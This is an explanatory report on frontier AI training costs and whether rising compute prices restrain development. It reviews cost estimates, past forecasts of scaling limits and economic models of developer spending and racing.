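# Do rising compute costs ever restrain frontier AI development?

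## What does it cost to build a frontier AI model?

A frontier AI model is one at or near the most capable in the world when its developer releases it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI build these models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialized chips, and the cost of those calculations has grown severalfold a year for most of a decade. Both the computing power and the chips that supply it are called "compute". Several proposed rules for AI would work by making compute scarcer or more expensive, so it matters for policy whether rising costs have ever made a developer train less, later or not at all.

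### Training, inference and FLOP

To train a model, the developer starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers, feeds in batches of text, images and other data, and shifts the numbers a little after each batch so that the model's predictions improve. A training run is this whole process from start to finish, and it takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The company then runs the finished model to answer users, which is called inference. Inference uses compute for every request, but it also brings in the revenue.

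Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that produces most of the public estimates in this field. An Nvidia H100, the chip the industry commonly uses for comparison, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP a second. At a quarter of that speed, one H100 would need more than 60,000 years to train Grok 4.

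*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP into dollars by dividing the size of the run by the work one chip does in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by the hourly price of a chip. It assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in the main stage of training and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a fifth the size of Grok 4's, needs about 110 million chip-hours at 25 percent of peak speed and costs roughly $225 million at $2 an hour. Across the two assumed ranges, the cost varies from $120 million to $560 million, and readers should allow for a similar margin around most published costs of single models.

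### The final run and the research before it

The cost given for a model in news reports is usually that of the final run, which produced the released version. Before that run, a developer also pays to experiment at various scales, generate artificial training data, test which ideas work, and train models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the two kinds of spending at the three companies with usable accounts. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The last two are much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their finances when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

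Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and about $1.8 billion on inference. It worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors before the year ended. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive of the final training runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost by multiplying 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips by 90 to 165 days and by the hourly rent.

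The sample is only three companies, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation. The main finding still holds, since even MiniMax spent more than three-quarters of its research compute on something other than final runs.

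Compute for final training runs can fall while a company's spending on research compute rises, so looking only at final runs can mislead. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less compute in GPT-5's final training run than in GPT-4.5's, while the company's research compute spending went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### Counting the cost of chips that outlast the run

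A developer that buys a cluster of chips can go on using it after the run ends, so charging the whole purchase to one model would overstate what the model cost. The usual remedy is amortization, which charges the run only for the value that the chips lose while it lasts. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, worked this out for 41 models that were each among the ten largest by training compute at release. Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, and the paper's depreciation rate leaves a chip worth about 72 percent of its price after a year. The formula is:

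amortized cost ≈ value of a chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value. Using a new $1 billion cluster for a three-month training run therefore adds about $80 million to the model's cost, before electricity.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had an amortized cost of $40 million and used hardware priced at $800 million. The amortized cost is what a company that already has chips would spend on another run. The hardware price is closer to what a newcomer must raise, although a newcomer can also rent, as OpenAI did for nearly all its compute in 2024. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as amortized costs.

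On average, AI chips made up 44 percent of the amortized cost of a final training run. Other server parts made up 29 percent, the networking that connects servers into a cluster 17 percent, and energy 9 percent. These shares leave out the data center building, training data and staff. When Cottier and colleagues added staff and experiments for four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), pay and stock for researchers and engineers made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, computing hardware 47 to 64 percent, and energy only 2 to 6 percent.

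That calculation assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Denain and Wu's company accounts imply a multiple of roughly 4 to 10, measured in dollars. Part of the difference comes from research that belongs to no single model, but the gap also suggests that the 2024 paper understated compute and so overstated staff's share of the cost. Newer company-wide figures also suggest this. Epoch AI estimates that research compute made up 42 percent of Anthropic's total expenses in 2025, 45 percent of MiniMax's in the first nine months of that year and 59 percent of Z.ai's in the first half. Staff made up 15 percent at MiniMax and 23 percent at Z.ai.

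### How fast the bill is growing

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that pace the most expensive run would pass $1 billion around the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts more recent growth in cost at about 3.5 times a year and growth in compute per run at about 5 times a year since 2020.

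Company accounts show a similar rise in total spending. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which covers inference as well as research, rises from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It grows about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period | Source |
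|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost of a frontier run | 2.4× | 2016–2023 | Cottier and colleagues |
| Cost of a frontier run, newer estimate | 3.5× | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Compute used in a frontier run | 5× | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Compute in all AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's total compute spending | 4× | since 2023 | Epoch AI |

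### Why spending rises while compute gets cheaper

In the table, the cost of a run and performance per dollar rise together. These trends are consistent because "cost" can mean either total spending or the unit price of compute, which is the price of a fixed amount of computing. Total spending on a run has risen, while the unit price has fallen over the long run.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run this year and wants to use five times the compute next year. If chips by then deliver 1.49 times as much compute per dollar, each unit of compute will cost about 67 percent of what it does now. The new run will cost 5 × 0.67 × $100 million, or about $336 million, so the bill more than triples even though the unit price falls by a third. That increase is close to the growth of 3.5 times a year that Epoch AI measured, but the comparison is rough because the two rates cover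 different periods. A year later, at the same rates, the bill would be about $1.1 billion.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gave the same account of the industry as a whole, with usage growing faster than compute gets cheaper, and expected the largest cloud companies to put nearly $700 billion into capital expenditure in 2026. (Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings; a data center that draws one gigawatt takes about $38 billion of it.)

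The unit price of compute does not fall smoothly. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar stayed almost flat through the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The price of renting a chip can also rise, as it did in 2026. Two developers can pay different prices in the same month, depending on their contracts. Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on short-term compute that "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

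### What counts as restraint

In this report, restraint means that developers train less, later, elsewhere or not at all because of cost, compared with what they would otherwise have done.

A developer may shrink or drop a planned run. Or its runs may keep getting bigger but at a slower pace, so that a given size arrives a year or two late. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the company's forecast for 2027 implies growth closer to 2.5 times a year. Cost may or may not be a reason for the expected slowdown.

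Rising costs may also reduce the number of developers. Cottier and colleagues expected that only a handful of large companies and governments would be able to pay for frontier models if the trend continued. The remaining developers might train as much as before, or more, so higher costs would change who builds frontier models but might not limit the models' size. Finally, developers may move training to places with cheaper power, easier permits or better access to chips. If a country raised costs within its borders, less training would happen there, but the worldwide total might not fall.

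Anthropic's spending curve cannot show whether cost matters to AI developers. Suppose the developer whose bill went from $100 million to $336 million would have bought eight times the compute instead of five if chips had been half the price. The price then limited the run to five-eighths of the size it would otherwise have reached, even though spending more than tripled. In this weak sense, any price above zero restrains development. The comparison that matters for policy is narrower, between what developers did when compute became more expensive or harder to finance and what they would have done otherwise.

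Income complicates the comparison, because developers weigh the cost of compute against what they expect to earn from it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute expense in the first half of 2025 was $2.3 billion, about twice its revenue of $1.2 billion. A year later the expense had nearly quadrupled to $8.9 billion, but revenue had reached $16.3 billion, so compute had fallen to about 55% of revenue. Anthropic could hardly have spent as much if its revenue had stayed at its 2025 level.

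Developers also spend money in expectation of future revenue. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI earned about $6 billion in revenue during the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was its leading model, and spent about $4 billion on the inference behind that revenue. The remaining $2 billion did not cover the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research in the four months before the launch. Investors make up the difference because they expect later models to earn far more. This spending could continue despite a large rise in the price of compute, but it could shrink quickly if investors' expectations fell, even if the price did not change.

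A slowdown in compute growth doesn't prove that cost is restraining development, either. The compute in newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since. The slower growth may reflect chip prices, but it may equally reflect how fast factories can make chips, or the roughly two years it takes to build a gigawatt-scale data center. OpenAI's smaller final training run for GPT-5 is similarly ambiguous. Epoch AI attributes it mostly to competition, which left OpenAI too little time to scale up its newer training methods. Telling these explanations apart requires cases in which compute became more expensive or ran short for reasons unrelated to how promising AI looked at the time.

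## Have forecasts that cost would stop AI scaling come true?

Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly predicted that training runs would soon become too expensive to keep growing, and several of the predicted dates have now passed. Growth did slow from the rate the early forecasters started from, about when they expected, but training runs kept getting larger and spending on them kept rising.

### Forecasts built on the 2018 trend

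In 2018 OpenAI published "AI and Compute", a survey of the largest AI experiments since 2012. The compute used in record-setting experiments had doubled about every three and a half months, growing roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long developers could afford to keep increasing the compute used in the largest AI experiments. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments, and assumed that the price of compute falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years. On those figures, the cost of the largest experiment rises tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey set the most a private company could spend on one experiment at $20 billion, about the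 size of Amazon's or Google's entire research budget. Companies would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years, or during 2022. The US government could perhaps spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of gross domestic product, and would reach its limit in 2023 or 2024.

Carey's trend implied a run of about 10^27 FLOP by early 2022. Grok 4, the largest known run, reached half that size in 2025. Tenfold annual growth had therefore ended, as Carey said it must, but the spending ceilings had little to do with it. GPT-4 was trained in 2022 at an amortized cost of about $40 million, one five-hundredth of the supposed limit on private spending. Carey's dates did hold as upper bounds on how long the trend could last, which is how Carey presented them.

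In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel used Carey's numbers to argue that if compute had grown faster than people realized, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was also harder to sustain. He expected progress to slow "pretty soon" but gave no date. Compute growth did slow, but progress did not. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from METR's finding that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

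*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) based its forecast on the returns to compute rather than on budgets. The researchers compared compute with error rates in results from 1,058 research papers on tasks such as image recognition and translation. In theory, the compute needed should rise with at least the fourth power of performance. In image recognition, they found that it rose with about the ninth power when they counted operations and about the fourteenth when they counted the hardware used. Cutting the error on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from 11.5 to 5 percent would take about 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion on the hardware of the day. They did not expect anyone to pay that, and concluded that computational limits would "soon" constrain the field and push it toward more efficient methods.

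Such a bill is calculated with hardware and algorithms held fixed, so it would fall as they improve. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. If performance per dollar also improves 1.35 times a year, a 100,000-fold gap closes in about eleven years with no increase in spending. The bigger problem is that they priced one benchmark at a time. Nobody would spend $100 billion on an image classifier, but a language model that serves hundreds of millions of people for many purposes can earn back a far larger training bill.

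In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) assumed that compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months, as in the original trend, and priced it at Google's cloud rates. On that path, a single training run would cost more than a peak year of the Apollo program by October 2024 and as much as the entire US GDP by June 2026. Falling prices would delay the GDP date only to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two. They also calculated that by December 2025, before the cost of a run reached US GDP, one model would need every GPU in every data center for three years.

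Lohn and Musser therefore expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest. They suspected that it already had, because GPT-3 in 2020 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days of compute when the trend implied 20,000. (One petaFLOPS-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.) They were right that the trend would break. If it had continued, a training run in mid-2025 would have used about 900 times as much compute as Grok 4. They were less accurate about strategy. They thought future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and advised governments to invest in researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, which covers Lohn's follow-up of December 2023, still describes demand for the largest models as slowing, although Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled that year.

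### A slower trend moves the date by a decade

Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, warned in 2023 that the hardware for one frontier model could theoretically cost more than US GDP by around the mid-2030s, as Meyer (2024) reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. A 2022 paper Heim coauthored found that compute for the most capable models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Jaime Sevilla, the paper's lead author and the director of Epoch AI, told Meyer that compute was growing fourfold a year and efficiency 1.3-fold, so cost was roughly tripling each year.

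The date when hardware cost would exceed the size of the US economy, about $30 trillion, depends heavily on the growth rate. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million in early 2023. By a rough calculation, if hardware cost grows 2.4 times a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues measured, it passes $30 trillion in 2035. At 3.5 times a year, Epoch AI's newer figure, it does so in 2031. If it doubled every 3.4 months, as in Lohn and Musser's projection at constant prices, it would do so in 2027. The early forecasters extended a rate taken from a few record-setting experiments over six years, which brought the date forward by years.

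Heim did not expect anyone to train such a model, and told Meyer that even a training run costing 1 percent of GDP would have to produce a very capable model. The estimate gives the latest date by which cost growth must slow, and that date has not arrived.

### Budgets grew, but single runs took less of them

Forecasters who expected cost to limit AI scaling often underestimated how much companies would spend. Carey's $20 billion ceiling was for a single experiment by the richest technology companies. OpenAI, which was a small research organization in 2018, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels economic policy institute, thought AI infrastructure could require more than $1 trillion of hardware by the mid-2030s. Spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching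 $1 trillion a year in 2026.

People inside the industry, by contrast, overestimated how much single training runs would cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model", according to Meyer. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, Grok 4's final run would have cost about $1.1 billion. Estimates from rental prices average about twice the amortized cost, so the amortized cost was probably closer to $500 million. Developers have disclosed little about their closed models since early 2025, so larger runs may exist, but on the public evidence Amodei's $10 billion figure was too high by a factor of ten or more.

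OpenAI's projected research compute spending for 2025 came close to Amodei's $10 billion figure, but most of it went to experiments and unreleased models.

One reason is that a giant run leaves fewer chips for everything else. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which Josh You of Epoch AI called "pretty irresponsible" in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, since OpenAI also needed the chips to answer users and run experiments. Developers also found other ways to turn compute into better models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers could test such methods at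 small scale first. GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, which broke OpenAI's pattern of using about 100 times more compute in each generation.

Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could complete those runs in a month. A company with a data center that large can train one enormous model or try many ideas at the scale of GPT-4.

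| Forecast | Growth assumed | Price of compute assumed | Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | 10× a year | Falls 10× every 4–12 years | Companies reach their limit in 2022, the US government by 2024 | Trend ended earlier, far below both limits |
| Garfinkel, 2018 | As Carey | As Carey | Progress slows "pretty soon" | Compute growth slowed, progress did not |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | 10× a year, 2012–2019 | Constant | Limits bind "soon" | Frontier runs grew about 5× a year |
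| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Doubles every 3.4 months | Constant, or halves every 2–4 years | Trend breaks by 2025 | Trend broke, spending kept rising |
| Heim, 2023, in Meyer | About 4× a year | Falls about 1.3× a year | One run costs US GDP in the mid-2030s | Not yet due |
| Amodei, 2023, in Meyer | Not given | Not given | $1 billion run in 2024, $10 billion in 2025 | About $1 billion in 2025 at rental prices |

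### Longer waits for each larger cluster

Newer forecasts start from how long projects take rather than how much a company can afford in total. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that the growth of compute would slow because each tenfold increase adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Renting up to $30 million worth of chips takes almost no time, buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. Beyond $10 billion, companies need very large sites and new power plants, which take two to three years. At about $300 billion, the world needs new chip factories, which take four to five years.

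Long waits would matter less if investors funded several steps at once. Epoch AI thinks they won't because the returns are too uncertain, and points to the disbelief that met Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion in early 2024. Investors will more likely fund one tenfold step, see what it earns and then decide on the next. If the first step takes two years, the second three and the third four, compute growth slows from about 3.2 times a year to 2.2 and then 1.8, even though investors fund every step.

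Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, whose compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace, the company's compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, or about 2035 with longer waits. Final training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of the chips.

Epoch AI lists several weak points in the argument. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years is typical, and better evidence about returns could let investors commit earlier. OpenAI's spending has also sped up since the forecast, and it plans to spend about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. This is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but the argument is about sites and factories that companies must order years ahead, so it will be easier to test later in the decade.

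### The labs' share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta used much of the rest for work such as recommending content, and cloud companies rented out another portion. The two labs' compute can therefore grow faster than the world's supply of chips if they take a larger share of it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of its successor.

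The two labs' share of the world's computing power can't grow indefinitely. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they reach about 80 percent within five years. Supply may grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips rises about 2.5 times a year. If the whole stock settled at that rate, the labs would reach 80 percent in about three years.

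After that the labs could add compute only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth in compute would then require capital expenditure to more than double each year, even allowing for better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise compute would grow much more slowly. It would still increase, because even a flat budget adds chips every year and each generation of chips is better.

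*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, estimates how much AI scaling would slow once budgets stop growing. The cost of a single training system multiplies by 2.35 each year and would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Spending $770 billion seems out of reach without a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, compute per system can increase only through better chips, by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 3.55. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050. One reply estimated a factor of 1.56 a year because chip production would keep expanding.

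Scarcity could also raise the price of compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026) compares the tenfold growth of Anthropic's revenue in a year with the tripling of the labs' compute. If revenue kept growing that fast, labs could bid far more for each chip. Compute would then be expensive because the labs were earning so much from it, so a high price alone would be poor evidence that cost was holding them back.

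### How long a run is worth continuing

Developers have also increased training compute by letting runs last longer. In a study of 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Longer runs have an economic limit, because algorithms and chips improve while a run is under way. A developer who starts later can use the better ones and may overtake a rival who started early.

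A simple version of the calculation gives Epoch AI's result. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so that together they improve about 4.05-fold. A run that lasts T years and must finish on a fixed date has to start T years before it, with methods and chips that are worse by a factor of 4.05^T. The useful compute is then proportional to:

T × 4.05^(−T)

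The best length for a training run is T = 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or about 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's range is 6 to 14 months, and faster progress in algorithms would shorten it. At the current pace, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, though the plausible dates run from August 2025 to September 2029. To keep compute growing fivefold a year without longer runs, a developer would then have to increase its cluster's computing power fivefold a year instead of about 3.6-fold, and the bill would rise faster.

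### What slower compute growth would do to capability

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress. In their model a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and algorithms improve only as fast as researchers can run experiments, which also takes compute. Because both time horizons and OpenAI's research compute had grown at steady rates, the model implies that one is proportional to the other:

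future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

In one paper's model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete. Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028, the model predicts that AI able to complete a one-month task half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. The paper also compared AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods stay the same. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted, with some leveling off among the largest models.

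Newer measurements do not fit the proportional rule. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours. At that pace, horizons would pass a working month of about 170 hours in the autumn of 2027, before either of Whitfill and colleagues' dates. Compute and horizons had grown at nearly the same rate in their data, so if the rule still held, compute would now be growing about tenfold a year too. OpenAI's grew about fourfold in 2025, and Epoch AI expected about the same in 2026. METR's newer tasks differ from the old ones, which may explain part of the gap. AI systems may also be doing enough of the research themselves that progress no longer depends on compute alone, a case Whitfill and colleagues deliberately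 left out. If so, a cost-driven slowdown in compute would delay AI progress by less than their model predicts.

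## When should a higher price of compute reduce training?

Most forecasts of a halt to AI scaling compared the cost of a training run with the largest sum a company or government could afford. Economic theory starts instead from how much compute is worth buying at the going price, which depends on what a developer earns from extra compute, what its rivals do, and how much money it can raise. Three simple models cover these cases. When the price rises for everyone, developers buy less compute in all three, but they spend less only if they have neither close rivals nor a fixed budget.

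Economists measure the response to price as an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 percent. If developers buy 1 percent less compute when the price rises by 1 percent, the elasticity is −1 and their spending stays the same. If they buy 2 percent less, their spending falls.

### A developer that weighs returns against price

Suppose a developer has no close rivals and can borrow whatever it needs. It buys an amount of compute C at a unit price p and earns revenue of A·C^b. A stands for how much customers value AI. The exponent b lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly returns diminish. With b = 0.5, four times the compute brings in twice the revenue. The developer's profit is:

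profit = A·C^b − p·C

The developer should keep buying until the last unit of compute earns just what it costs. One more unit earns b·A·C^(b−1), and setting this equal to p gives the best choice:

C = (b·A ÷ p)^(1 ÷ (1 − b))

For a given b, the amount of compute a developer buys depends only on the ratio of A to p. Suppose A is $2 billion, b is 0.5 and p, the price of a unit of compute, is $100 million. The developer buys 100 units for $10 billion and earns $20 billion. If the price doubles, it buys only 25 units, for $5 billion. If A then doubles too, it goes back to 100 units and spends $20 billion. Higher expected returns can therefore fully offset the effect of a higher price on the amount of compute bought.

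The elasticity in this model is −1 ÷ (1 − b), so developers respond more to price when returns diminish slowly. With b = 0.2, doubling the price cuts compute to 42 percent of its earlier level. With b = 0.8, it cuts compute to 3 percent, because much of that compute was barely worth its original price. If b is 1 or more, the model has no finite optimal amount of compute, and the developer buys until it runs out of money, chips or customers.

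A strong response to price can also be hard to see while AI is growing. If b = 0.5, A grows about 1.5-fold a year, and chips deliver 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year, then compute grows fivefold a year. If the price ends one year at twice the level developers expected, a developer uses a quarter of the compute it had planned, which is still 1.25 times as much as the year before. It reaches any given run size about ten months late.

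### Is training growing faster than profit can justify?

In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) worked out a more detailed version for a company that trains a language model and sells its output. The company chooses the model's size, the amount of training text and the amount of output to sell. Quality improves only if size and text grow together, and each customer starts paying once quality passes a personal threshold. The company is a monopoly that maximizes profit and gets its training text for free.

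The results depend on how quickly customers' willingness to pay levels off as quality improves. In the default case, each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the company's price. In the most generous case, the price rises in proportion to quality. For each case, Hao and Merrill derived an upper limit on how fast profitable training spending can grow. In the default case, the limit is proportional to compute per dollar, so doubling the price of compute halves the limit on spending and cuts the limit on compute to a quarter. The simple model with b = 0.5 gives the same result.

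The limit also rises as algorithms improve. Hao and Merrill took two growth rates from Epoch AI's dashboard, 1.37 times a year for compute per dollar and 3 times a year for algorithms. Multiplied together, these rates allow training spending to grow 4.11 times a year. They compared this with the actual growth in training, 5 times a year, and concluded that training is growing too fast to be profitable in the default case.

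That comparison mixes units, because the limit is in dollars and Epoch AI's fivefold figure measures compute in FLOP. If compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, five times the compute costs 3.65 times as much (5 ÷ 1.37). Epoch AI also estimates directly that the cost of a frontier run grows about 3.5 times a year. Both figures are below the limit of 4.11, so the default case gives no evidence of overspending.

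Growth below an upper limit may still be too fast to be profitable, and Hao and Merrill expect that further work could tighten their limits. They use a separate formula for cases between their default assumption about customers' willingness to pay and the most generous one. This formula is much stricter near the default, where it allows growth of only about 1.37 times a year. By this formula, today's growth is profitable only if willingness to pay is at least 77 percent of the way from the default to the most generous case. Converting compute to dollars lowers this threshold to about 62 percent.

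The conclusion about slower hardware progress still holds after the correction. If chips stopped improving, fivefold growth in compute would need fivefold growth in spending. The model allows threefold growth in the default case and 4.66-fold in the most generous one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Hao and Merrill find his view consistent with their model as long as chips or algorithms keep improving and training data does not run short.

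A company that has already trained on all its text gains nothing from a larger run, so a higher price of compute should not change the size of its run unless the run becomes unprofitable. If the price doubles, the company pays twice as much for the same run. As chips improve 1.37-fold a year, its training bill should fall by about 27 percent a year. Actual bills have grown quickly, so either developers have found enough new data, some of it artificial, or they are spending more than is optimal under this model.

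### A contest for a prize

Hao and Merrill left out competition, which may matter more than anything in their model. Suppose n developers compete for a prize worth V, such as leadership of the AI market, and each developer's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute they buy. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

If a developer buys C and its rivals together buy R, its expected profit is V·C ÷ (C + R) − p·C. One more unit of compute adds V·R ÷ (C + R)² to its expected winnings, and it buys until this equals p. When all the developers are alike, R is (n − 1)·C, which gives:

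p·C = V·(n − 1) ÷ n²

In this model, each developer's spending does not depend on the price of compute. If two developers compete for a $100 billion prize, each spends $25 billion. If the price of compute doubles, each still spends $25 billion but gets half as much compute. Each still has an even chance of winning, and neither gains by changing its budget. Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete for newly issued coins, works in nearly the same way.

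Total spending rises with the number of rivals. Three spend $22 billion each, or $67 billion together, and ten spend $90 billion together. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, gives the same formula with an extra factor for how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. If that factor is low, developers spend less, but their spending still does not depend on the price of compute.

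Other kinds of contest give similar results. In *Search Contests* (2026), rivals pay for one attempt after another until they get a result good enough to stop, much as AI developers pay for experiments. On average, their combined spending equals the value of the prize, so a higher cost per attempt reduces the number of attempts but not the total spent. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that when rivals move one after another, a few of them are enough to bring total spending close to the value of the prize.

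A price rise that affects only one rival does change spending. Under Corchón's formulas for developers with different costs, if the price doubles for one of two rivals, each spends about $22 billion instead of $25 billion, and the one paying the higher price wins a third of the time. With three rivals, a developer that pays at least twice the others' price does best to drop out. The other two then raise their spending from $22 billion to $25 billion each, but the industry's total compute falls by a quarter.

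The number of rivals can also depend on the cost of entry. Each developer expects a profit of V ÷ n², so developers keep entering until that profit falls to the cost of entry. If entry costs $4 billion, a $100 billion prize supports five developers. If that cost is mostly compute and the price of compute doubles, entry costs nearly $8 billion, and only three developers can expect to recover it.

The contest model's weakest assumption is that the prize is fixed. Developers also need compute to answer users, so a higher price can make winning less valuable and thereby reduce spending. Compute can also enlarge the market. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a market in which a better AI model wins customers from rivals but also attracts people who would otherwise use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Attracting those people takes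 nothing from the other sellers. The direct effect of competition in this market is too little investment, and overinvestment requires unusually high profit margins or strategic reactions by rivals. A developer in such a market responds to the price of compute partly as a developer without rivals would.

### The racing argument

People in the AI industry often argue that developers cannot slow down, because a rival would take the lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the labs' speed comes from this competition. In its model, three labs go through a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy all three labs' stakes, but each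 lab counts only its own loss.

In Gan's calibration, the racing labs finish the period in 18 months. If one rule set the same research share for all of them to maximize their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months. Racing also raises the risk of catastrophe above its level under the common rule, both because the labs are in a contest and because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing only the contest closes more than 90 percent of this gap in risk. At a 25 percent chance, it closes 69 percent. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the other cause is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65 percent in the first scenario and 44 percent in the second.

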